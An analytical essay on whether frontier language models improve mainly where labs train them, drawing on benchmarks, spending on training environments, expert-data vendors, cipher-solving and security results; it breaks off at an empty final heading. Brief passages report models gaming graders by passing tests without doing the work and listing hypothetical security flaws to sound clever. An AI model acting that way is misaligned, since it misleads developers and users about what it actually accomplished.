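# Have capability gains in frontier language models been concentrated where labs focus their training?

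## What is being claimed, and what would count against it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The strongest ones, known as frontier models, come from a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each company replaces its best model every few months. The new models write better code and solve harder mathematics problems than the old ones. Some researchers hold that models improve mainly at what their developers train them to do, especially coding and mathematics. Others think they have improved at nearly everything. This dispute about capability gain, the rise in what models can do between two dates, matters for forecasting. If gains stay where developers put in work, models will not get better at law or management until someone funds work on those fields.

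### How developers train and test a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, to predict what comes next, such as "Paris" after "the capital of France is". Developers then shape the model's behaviour and skills through further training, called post-training. They may, for instance, train it on thousands of well-written answers so that it produces similar ones.

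In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) writes that labs added a major new stage to post-training in 2025, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The check can compare a mathematical answer with a known one or run a program against a test suite.

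Much of this practice happens in RL environments, which are simulated tasks with tools and a grader. A developer might build a mock online shop, give the model a browser, and have a program check whether the right item is in the basket.

Researchers measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A well-known one is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but top models now do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish them, as Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says such tests are usually text-only, easy to grade, and short enough for an expert to finish in several hours. These criteria exclude most work whose quality only a skilled person can judge, so a model could improve a great deal at such work without the improvement showing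 up in any classic benchmark.

The evaluation group METR uses a different measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At the 50% rate, a model with a two-hour horizon finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software projects, so the time horizon also mainly measures progress in a field that developers train for.

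### Three versions of the claim

The strictest version, the narrow claim, is that models improve only at tasks for which somebody trained them. Scores should then stay flat on any task that developers have ignored, and a clear rise on such a task would count against the claim. At least one such rise may have occurred, on a set of Epoch AI puzzles that are comparable to chess puzzles but come from a game it does not disclose. Greg Burnham's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that models have improved at these puzzles, although it seems unlikely that any developer post-trained on the game. Outsiders can't be sure, because the companies don't publish their training data, and the puzzles may also resemble others that models do practise on. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the narrow claim taken literally.

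The graded claim is that models gain fastest where developers train them and more slowly elsewhere. It predicts some improvement nearly everywhere, with a gap between the fields developers work on and the rest that widens with each release. Evidence against it would be a broad set of neglected tasks on which models gained as much as they did in coding over the same releases. The claim is uninformative until someone estimates the size of the gap, because it would be true whether training on code passed on 5% or 90% of its benefit to other work, and those two cases imply very different futures.

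The even claim is that models gain about equally everywhere. A developer that concentrated on one field and pulled ahead only there would be evidence against it. Anthropic may be such a developer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a newsletter post from November 2025, finds that Anthropic's Claude models do better than their overall standing would suggest at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps using tools, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern fits what the public knows about Anthropic's priorities, but it is only borderline statistically significant.

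"Equally" also needs a scale. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% are both ten points, but the first cuts errors by a fifth and the second by ten elevenths.

### Level and rate

Much of the evidence in this debate concerns how good models are at one date rather than how fast they improve. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) gives a popular example. A leading model can restructure a program of 100,000 lines, yet the same model may advise a user who wants to wash a car to walk to the car wash because it is only 50 metres away. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. It is real, but it does not show which abilities are improving faster. Suppose a model scores 6 at coding and 2 at everyday planning on a common scale, and its successor scores 7 and 3. The successor is just as jagged, even though both abilities have improved by the same amount.

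Measurements at several dates are rarer. *AI in 2025* (Leech, 2025), the editorial to a yearly review of AI safety research, gives a small set for four OpenAI models. It uses ADeLe, which rates a model on separate abilities, on a scale tied to how rare each level of ability is among people. The standard deviation of a model's ratings, which measures how widely its abilities vary around their average, was 0.50 for GPT-3, 0.83 for both GPT-4 and o1, and 0.89 for o3. Only o3 did worse than its predecessor on any of the abilities, and it did so on 11% of them.

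If every ability had risen by the same amount, the spread would not have changed. It grew most between GPT-3 and GPT-4, before RLVR became a standard stage of training, which counts against the view that RLVR alone causes jaggedness. The spread stayed the same between GPT-4 and o1, which could mean that abilities rose equally or that some overtook others. The falls in o3 are also hard to interpret, because a model that declines to answer may look like a model that can't. All of this is weak evidence because it comes from four models made by one company.

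Newer results often concern the level of capability too. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them led Epoch's overall capability index. A single round of testing can't show how quickly models are approaching that standard.

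Some reported unevenness is between models rather than within one. In a 2026 post described in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy argued that people who know AI through a free voice assistant and people who pay for the strongest coding agents misunderstand each other. The two groups use different models. A fair comparison would test the same model on both casual questions and coding, then repeat the tests on its successor.

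### Three explanations that usually coincide

If gains in coding really have been larger, there are at least three possible reasons: developers target coding deliberately because customers pay for it, programs can check code automatically, and the web holds a vast amount of code to learn from. These explanations lead to different expectations about other fields. If automatic checking is the reason, fields without it will lag however much developers spend on them. If targeting is the reason, those fields will lag only until a developer targets them. If the supply of data is the reason, the fields likely to lag are those in which people write little down.

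In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei bases his prediction only on whether a task can be checked. Wei expects AI to be much smarter at verifiable tasks because they are so much easier to solve. Karpathy made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. A model can practise a task, Karpathy wrote, if it can start afresh, make many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt rewarded automatically. Karpathy argued that such tasks progress rapidly, while creative and strategic work, and work that calls for context and common sense, will "lag by comparison".

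By April 2026 Karpathy had added a second factor. At an event for company founders, he explained jaggedness as some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". The written summary of the talk describes a spike in capability as roughly the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. A language model drafted the summary and Karpathy read it through before posting it, so the exact formula deserves less weight than what he said in the talk. The formula also doesn't quite fit chess, his own leading example of a spike, because chess is worth very little to an AI company and one factor near zero brings the whole product near zero. Economic value also seems to act through training attention, since companies build more training environments for what sells, so the formula would count it twice.

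Chess is a good case for distinguishing the three explanations. A program can tell who won, and people have recorded enormous numbers of games, so the checking and data explanations both predict gains in chess, while commercial targeting does not. OpenAI's GPT-4 played much better than its predecessor GPT-3.5, which Karpathy attributes to someone at OpenAI deciding to add a large amount of chess to the pretraining data. If he is right, automatic checking had nothing to do with the jump, because pretraining doesn't use it, and what changed was a developer's decision to include games that had existed for years. The anecdote doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the added games, because GPT-4 was also better than GPT-3.5 at most other things.

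Epoch AI reports that on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must build a large software package from scratch, models do nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in those with a lot. This suggests that, within coding, abundant data matters less than one might guess, and that skill carries over from one programming language to another. It is harder to tell whether coding skill carries over to other kinds of tasks.

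Automatic checking also affects the evidence, because the gains it brings are, as The Decoder puts it, "especially measurable". Where there is no easy way to check answers, developers have less to train against and researchers have less to measure with. A lack of recorded gains in writing or consulting is therefore only weak evidence that models haven't improved at them.

### Who holds which version

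Karpathy holds the graded claim but leans towards the narrow one. He said in the 2026 talk that models "stagnate or remain rough around the edges" outside the fields they practise in. In his own work, he kept asking models to simplify a small teaching program and they could not do it, which he attributed to their training not rewarding elegance. He doesn't regard this as a permanent limit, because he thinks almost anything can be made checkable to some extent and that a panel of models might judge even writing tolerably well.

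*Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* (Ng, 2025) makes a plainer form of the graded claim. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who writes a weekly letter for the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes progress as piecemeal. To make a model good at a particular programming language, or sensible about a niche in healthcare or finance, researchers find or generate a lot of data for that domain and clean it. To make it use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng observes that people generalise far more widely from far less practice. But he also says that models do generalise to a limited degree, and he expects this and the piecemeal work together to keep progress rapid. His account relies on targeting and data, and involves automatic checking only through the practice environments.

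Leech comes closest to the narrow claim. He judged that models improved in 2025 at some things that developers had explicitly optimised, such as coding and reading text in images, and "did not hugely improve on everything else". The word "hugely" allows for some spillover. Leech also guessed, with low confidence, that real gains in general capability made up only about a quarter of apparent progress. He divided the rest equally among test questions that had leaked into training data, training aimed at particular benchmarks, and training aimed at a few narrow uses.

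Some writers on AI safety express a similar idea in terms from psychology. Crystallized intelligence is what a person has already learned, and fluid intelligence is the ability to work out something unfamiliar. These writers think language models have a great deal of the first and rather little of the second, and that models are easy to overrate because their learned skills cover so many tasks. This is usually a claim about degree, so it is another form of the graded claim. If models rely mostly on learned skills, they should gain most where developers can supply more to learn from. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested part of this view by having models play a complex board game repeatedly, and found little evidence that they learned from the experience. Newer models do beat older ones at the undisclosed-game puzzles. Both results can hold, because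 each new model may start out better prepared for unfamiliar games and still fail to improve at one while playing it.

### The "deep" world and the "contingent" world

The sharpest statement of the dispute is in the post about Claude's profile in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose writers speak for themselves, not for the organisation. Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together, and the post describes two hypothetical worlds in which that would happen.

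In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others. Scores rise together there only because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on each ability. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, is an example of the contingent pattern, since it was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. Early language models are an example of the deep pattern, since they learned only to predict web text but beat specialised programs at a range of language tasks.

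Benchmark scores would look much the same whether capabilities improve evenly or mainly where labs focus their training, because a company with enough money could improve every tested skill separately. Broad improvement is therefore weak evidence for even progress unless it includes tasks that nobody worked on. A fall in investment would also help distinguish the two claims, since progress that has to be paid for one skill at a time would slow with the spending.

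Epoch's post treats the Claude pattern as only slight evidence for the contingent world. It also proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure its questions haven't leaked into training data, and testing whether scores on it follow models' general level. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. There may also be a selection effect, because benchmarks that top models fail tend to attract attention. Burnham's later piece, from August 2026, is more open to the other possibility. It suggests that reinforcement learning may have crossed a threshold beyond which models are "getting better at everything all at once".

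Developers' spending is another clue. They invest heavily in specialised data and environments, which would be strange if their models' gains all came from one general ability. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, draws that inference in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that a company which expected its models to generalise well, or to learn on the job, would have no need to train them in a consultant's skill with presentation slides. But he also grants that building in a skill once is more efficient than having the model learn it again for every customer. A company might well spend this way even if the gains did come from one general ability.

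## Where have the laboratories put their training effort?

A developer's purchases are one of the few outside signs of what it trains its models to do. Researchers need such signs to test the graded claim, that models gain fastest where developers train them, because they have to establish where the effort went without looking at the gains. Otherwise, if a new model were much better at tax law than the old one, a supporter could conclude that the developer must have trained it on tax law, and if it were no better, that the developer had ignored tax law. The claim would then mean only that models gain most where they gain most, and either outcome would fit it.

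No frontier lab publishes a breakdown of its training by field. Outsiders have to infer it from reported spending, the professions that labs hire from, technical reports on some models, launch announcements and remarks by executives.

### Spending on environments and expert work

The best-known figure comes from The Information, a technology news site, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Barber and Denain cite it in a January 2026 article for Epoch AI's newsletter, which draws on answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gives a much lower figure. It estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and that this would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic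 was spending $90 million a year, fivefold growth would bring that to $450 million, less than half of $1 billion. The two figures could both be right, since Anthropic may have spent the rest on other fields or may never have turned the plan into contracts. But they leave a very wide range for the effort going into any one field.

Spending on expert-written data is better documented. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, pays professionals to write and grade training tasks. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report based on The Information's account of a financial document. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S.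 Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That figure covers much more than RL environments.

None of these totals is broken down by field, and a breakdown in dollars could mislead, because the same budget buys far more practice in mathematics or code than in biology. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000. A mathematics problem with a known answer is cheap to produce because it needs no simulated software, while a faithful copy of the workplace chat program Slack can cost around $300,000. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that one biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, whereas a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little.

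Spending on purchased tasks also leaves out most of the training effort. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and outsiders don't know how the company divides it between fields. Some purchases may also contribute nothing. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, reports that Chinese labs have started testing whether bought data improves their models and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be poor.

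The sources agree more on which fields get priority. A researcher told Barber and Denain that code and mathematics have the most environments because reinforcement learning for language models started there. Kourabi and Patel find that demand is highest for coding environments. They believe that buyers have acquired defunct start-ups for private code that the buyers can turn into new tasks.

### The professions that developers hire from

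Finance professionals, doctors and lawyers design tasks for developers and sometimes grade the answers, according to Kourabi and Patel. Mercor's contractors also include writers and researchers with doctorates. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a 凤凰网 feature about these workers, reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed marking criteria, known as rubrics, because no objective test shows whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good.

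Hiring is an uneven measure of training effort because developers need the most human graders in fields that lack automatic checks. A company could train far more on code than on law and still hire more lawyers than programmers to write rubrics. Hiring lawyers is therefore good evidence that a developer has targeted law, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much.

Headcounts are also uncertain. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says the company's network has more than five million experts, but 凤凰网 cites a Mercor figure of about 30,000 working in a given week. The workers often don't know whose model they are training. One former journalist in the feature joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and criteria. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and the project ended within days.

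### Technical reports, launches and statements of priority

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, disclose more about their training. Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Alibaba collected up to a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text for its specialised model Qwen2.5-Math. Such numbers are more reliable than a market estimate, but a count of coding tasks doesn't show what share of all training went to coding, and these disclosures reveal little about Claude, GPT or Gemini.

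Launch announcements are weak evidence of where laboratories put their training effort, because a company chooses which results to include after it has seen the scores. Epoch AI notes that Google's announcement of Gemini 3 listed results on nineteen benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported strong results on professional tasks in law, accounting and finance as well as on coding and mathematics. This range of results suggests very broad training targets, but a benchmark may appear in an announcement either because the company worked on it or because the model happened to do well. Using announced benchmarks to measure effort would therefore be circular, since high scores may be the reason those benchmarks were included.

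Benchmarks built by outside researchers don't have that fault, and they influence what developers work on. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, to a US government catalogue of occupations. They used a language model to label a sample of the tasks, and people checked some of the labels. Most of the benchmarking effort went into computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and law for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues think convenience explains this pattern better than economic value does, because benchmark builders favour tasks that are easy to specify and check.

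Law looks better covered in Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, where five of seven legal occupations have some coverage. The two results are compatible because Mercor counts an occupation as covered once one of its tasks has at least five benchmark prompts, so a field can score well with only a few prompts. The company also capped the number of benchmarks per field, partly because software engineering is so overrepresented. By Mercor's count, 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. This figure is provisional because it depends on 29 benchmarks. It also measures public testing, and a developer can train on a field that has no public benchmark.

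Companies' statements about their priorities are more direct evidence, though they are written for an audience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that its core business plan is to build AI that improves AI. This is consistent with Anthropic's emphasis on agentic coding, which is also reflected in its models' scores, but the filing doesn't show how much training goes to anything else.

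### How a weakness becomes training data

The machine-learning researcher Leandro von Werra describes the usual procedure in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*. A developer finds a benchmark on which its model does badly, generates similar tasks or solutions, discards those that fail a check, and trains on the rest.

SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, shows what this involves for bug fixing. According to Kourabi and Patel, its builders began with 450,000 proposed code changes from about 30,000 GitHub projects. They kept changes that the project had accepted, that came with a decent description of the problem, and that added or altered tests. A language model then wrote installation instructions for each project, and a program ran the tests before and after the human programmer's fix. The builders kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every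 failing test passed after it, and the fix broke nothing that had worked before. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty. Kourabi and Patel expect that the frontier labs automate this work in much the same way.

Developers also filter tasks by difficulty. A model learns nothing from a task if its attempts all fail or all succeed, because there are then no better attempts for training to favour. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One said a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Developers also have to repair graders repeatedly, because models find ways to pass a test without doing the work, such as by looking up a later version of the code that already has the bug fix.

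Automatic checks help developers at nearly every stage, from finding a model's weaknesses to removing faulty tasks and rewarding good attempts. A model's poor advice to a manager may never show up as a low score, and if it does, the developer has to pay experts to write rubrics before training can begin. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Labs therefore tend to target skills that are easy to check, and comparing coding with management can't separate the effect of targeting from that of easy checking. Law and medicine are more useful for this comparison, because developers pay for training in both even though much of the work has no automatic check.

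Von Werra himself puts most weight on data. He attributes progress in coding to the vast public record of software development, which includes discussions and earlier versions as well as finished programs. Scientific papers mostly report final results and leave out the failed experiments and arguments that led to them. In mathematics, developers can make up for missing data by generating solutions and checking them by computer, but in experimental science, checking an answer often requires running an experiment.

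Training of this kind may raise a model's benchmark score more than its skill. Von Werra warns that a model can become fitted to the type and format of a benchmark's questions, so that it scores very well but disappoints users. Benchmarks can also be faulty. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and that 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI had audited contained substantial faults.

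### Chess and GPT-5.2's writing

In two cases, people who have worked at OpenAI have linked a change in ability to a decision about training. One is Karpathy's claim that added chess data made GPT-4 a better player than GPT-3.5. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes an OpenAI paper from December 2023 that confirms part of this claim. GPT-4's pretraining data did include chess games, written as lists of moves. OpenAI kept only games between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player, so the selection was clearly deliberate.

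However, the passage does not compare GPT-4's data with GPT-3.5's, and the difference between the two generations is less clear than in the anecdote, because testers found that one version of GPT-3.5 also played at around 1800. A comparison between companies supports Karpathy better. Willison observed in November 2024 that no model from outside OpenAI had shown any talent for chess. Some of those models rivalled OpenAI's at most other tasks by then, so general ability alone would not explain the difference.

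In the other case, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had neglected writing while focusing on other skills. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, a questioner told him that users found GPT-5.2's writing unwieldy and hard to read compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports his reply that OpenAI had put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He hoped later versions would write better than GPT-4.5.

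Altman is in a position to know how OpenAI divided its effort, and the admission didn't flatter the company. The launches are consistent with his account. OpenAI had promoted GPT-4.5 partly for its writing, and GPT-5.2 mainly for spreadsheets, presentations, tool use and code. But he was explaining a result that users had already complained about, so his account isn't fully independent of those complaints, which rest on users' impressions rather than a measurement. Neglect could mean either that coding work damaged the writing or that nobody spent time on it. If the two fields only compete for staff and computing, a richer company could improve both at once.

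### The targets have widened

OpenAI trained o1, the model that began the current wave of reinforcement learning in 2024, on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) still found that the method worked best on such problems and that reasoning models struggled to improve where success was harder to define.

By January 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the market for training environments to grow fastest in office work, such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. One thought that mathematics "might be shrinking". Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites for its agents to practise on. At the usual price of about $20,000 each, even 500 would cost only $10 million. Companies were also building environments for chip design,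 accounting and medical records, and spending on music, photography and design had increased. OpenAI had also connected GPT-5 to a biology laboratory, where it proposed changes to a procedure, received the results and tried again.

The range of work covered by training has continued to widen. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody says the company is building for every profession, but he has a product to sell, and he concedes in his announcement that each of more than 800 American occupations still includes work on which nobody has evaluated a model.

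In a test of the graded claim, whether a field counts as targeted therefore depends on the date. Law could reasonably serve as an untargeted field when judging o1, but not GPT-5.2. It is also much easier to show that a developer has targeted a field than that it hasn't, because one contract is enough to show targeting, and a developer may target a field without disclosing it. The work of legal secretaries and court clerks seems likely to be untargeted, because Mercor's map shows that benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily and theirs barely at all. But much of their work involves the same documents, so training aimed at lawyers' tasks may also improve models at theirs.

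If developers have trained models in some of the fields that researchers label untargeted, without disclosing it, the difference between targeted and untargeted fields will look smaller than it is, and progress will seem more even than it is.

The ratings below are therefore rough judgments for late 2025 and 2026 that a statistical test could use as its measure of effort. A field rates high where several kinds of evidence suggest heavy investment, and medium where developers clearly buy data or hire experts but the scale is uncertain. It rates low where a developer has admitted neglect, or where benchmarks barely cover the field and there is no sign of hiring. The low ratings based on benchmarks alone are the least certain.

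| Field | Effort | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | High | Environments in the highest demand, according to Kourabi and Patel; a stated priority for GPT-5.2 |
| Mathematics | High, perhaps falling | Among the first fields for RL environments and still among the best supplied, according to Barber and Denain |
| Office software and web browsing | High | Hundreds of website copies bought by OpenAI; a main growth area for environments |
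| Finance and accounting | Medium | Finance professionals design tasks; both fields featured in the GPT-5.2 launch |
| Law | Medium | Lawyers design tasks, but law supplies only 0.3% of the agent-benchmark examples that Wang and colleagues counted |
| Medicine | Medium | Doctors design tasks; environments include medical-records software |
| Laboratory science | Medium, rising | OpenAI and Anthropic both have biology programmes, but experiments are slow and expensive |
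| General writing | Low for GPT-5.2, unknown since | Altman's admission, quoted by Search Engine Journal; Mercor's contractors include writers |
| Management | Low | 1.4% of agent-benchmark examples, although most of the work is digital |
| Clerical legal work | Low | Almost no benchmark coverage on Mercor's map; possible overlap with training for lawyers |
| Music, photography and design | Unknown, rising | Spending has picked up from an unknown starting point |
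| Chess | Unknown since GPT-4 | OpenAI selected games for GPT-4's pretraining, as Willison documents; no comparable disclosure for current models |

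## What do researchers who use models as general assistants report?

People use language models for nearly all kinds of work, most of which benchmarks leave out. In one day a scientist may ask a model to summarise a paper, criticise an argument, draft a grant application and plot some data. Someone who does this through several releases may notice a gain in a field that nobody has tested and no developer is known to have targeted. Many of these users think models have become better at almost everything. Others have seen little improvement, and some find new models worse at things they care about.

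### Reports of broad improvement

In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, how much more value they produced at work because of AI. The median answer was 1.3 times as much for March 2025 and twice as much for March 2026. Respondents gave both answers at the same time, so the 2025 figure depends on their memory. The sample also leans towards people who code. Respondents had programmed for twelve years on average, and half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Many of them would therefore have reported large gains even if models had improved only at coding.

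In an online discussion in 2025, one researcher who went through research notes with language models said they were very rapidly getting better at grasping concepts in fine detail. Another participant agreed that the models understood papers more accurately, but saw much slower progress at proving theorems and choosing what to research next. Models have since become far better at proving theorems, which developers can train with automatic checks, but it may take years to find out whether a model has chosen a good research direction.

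Some early users of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, noticed gains outside programming. Reviewers at the media company Every report in *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable* that Astra produced writing, consulting work and designs they wanted to keep, but that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 still did better on complicated apps. A commenter on a programmers' forum, apparently describing Astra, found it a huge jump over its predecessor for computer-aided design and circuit boards but not much different for programming. On OpenAI's launch page, Niko Grupen of the legal-AI company Harvey calls the model a significant improvement on complex legal tasks, though OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

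Labs may have targeted each of these fields in training. Developers hire lawyers to design training tasks, and OpenAI included a computer-aided design benchmark when it launched the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, the accounts suggest that a user can see more improvement outside programming than within it.

### Historical ciphers

Deciphering old coded letters is closer to a neglected field. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes how the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to read a letter written in 1809 to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter sets out troop positions in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. The model took six hours, and Church had to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. He gave it one blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, according to The News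 International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). The model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, jobs that different specialists normally do.

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, helped Church verify the result. He told AFP in October that people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. Researchers had been developing specialised code-breaking models for some time, but these solutions came after OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger general-purpose models.

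There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic trained its general-purpose models to read Napoleonic letters, so this looks like a large gain in a field that neither company had targeted. But deciphering draws on skills that developers do train, which makes the gain weaker evidence against the narrow claim. Leech listed reading text in images among the abilities explicitly optimised in 2025, and writing a program to try thousands of possible keys is coding. Some security tests also involve codes, including one that requires models to extract malware from network traffic and decrypt it.

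After Fable 5.1 produced a solution to a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, the security expert Bruce Schneier commented in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) that AI is good at work involving "lots of searching and testing". A model can apply a guessed key, check whether readable French comes out, and try another key if it doesn't. This kind of check helps the model solve the cipher even if it was never rewarded for deciphering during training. Easy checking could therefore explain a gain in a field that no developer had targeted.

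The check works only if the message is long enough. The mathematician Claude Shannon calculated that an English message in a simple cipher, where each letter stands for another, must be about 30 letters long before it is likely to have only one sensible reading. More complicated ciphers require longer messages. The cipher in Schneier's post has only two lines, and a reader linked to a purported refutation of the solution. Church's letter is much longer, so an accidental reading is far less likely.

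The models may also have improved less than the number of solved ciphers suggests. Many of these puzzles had "sat unattended", as Church puts it, because historians had more important problems, and he credits AI mostly with persistence. An older model might have solved some of them if anyone had asked it to. Tomokiyo expects some hard ciphers to remain unsolved for years because AI has less data relevant to them, which suggests that progress on ciphers also depends on the supply of data.

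### A security start-up that saw almost no improvement

In March 2025 a founder described the opposite experience at a start-up that used language models to search large programs for security flaws. Switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had improved the company's results at once. The next version of Sonnet brought a small gain, and the one after that a smaller gain. No other new model made a significant difference, although scores on public benchmarks kept rising. The founder asked other founders in several other industries, and most had noticed the same thing.

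This account deserves more weight than most because the team tried nearly every major release on its own private test. The founder suspected that AI companies had trained on benchmark questions, but also blamed the models' behavior. When told to report only flaws that an attacker could exploit, the models kept listing hypothetical ones, as if to sound clever to a user. One reader objected that the first reasoning models were poor agents, so a product that needed an agent would have gained little from them. Another cited a test by the search engine Kagi, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53%. The test's questions are unpublished, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the improvement.

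The founder proposed testing whether models' skills extended beyond ordinary software engineering by having them search for security flaws. Models soon improved greatly at this. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives results for Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest Claude model when the founder wrote, solved 35.9% of them with ten attempts at each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% about six months later. The founder had thought such challenges too small to resemble real work, but another benchmark, CyberGym, uses real open-source projects. Sonnet 4 discovered previously unknown flaws in about 2% of those projects, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 5%, or in more than 33% with thirty attempts.

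By April 2026 Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model too capable at hacking for general release. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the model found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, and combined them into a way to take over a machine. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, confirmed that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models. Two years before, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Some sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of security benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. If they are right, Mythos Preview was less exceptional, but models from more than one company had improved at security.

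Developers give different accounts of where these skills came from. Anthropic described Claude's earlier hacking ability as a by-product of building a generally useful assistant. But before Sonnet 4.5, it assigned a small research team to make the model better at finding and patching flaws, so the rise on Cybench reflects at least some deliberate targeting. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview in its security skills. It attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, as Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

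The best evidence of an untargeted gain comes from exploits, which are programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic had deliberately avoided improving Sonnet 4.5 at advanced exploitation, yet *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview's ability to write them a "step-change". Outsiders can't check what went into Mythos Preview's training. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, the skill probably came from training on code in general. But exploits are themselves code, so a gain in this closely related skill gives little reason to expect that practice at coding would make a model better at management or translation.

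### Complaints about newer models

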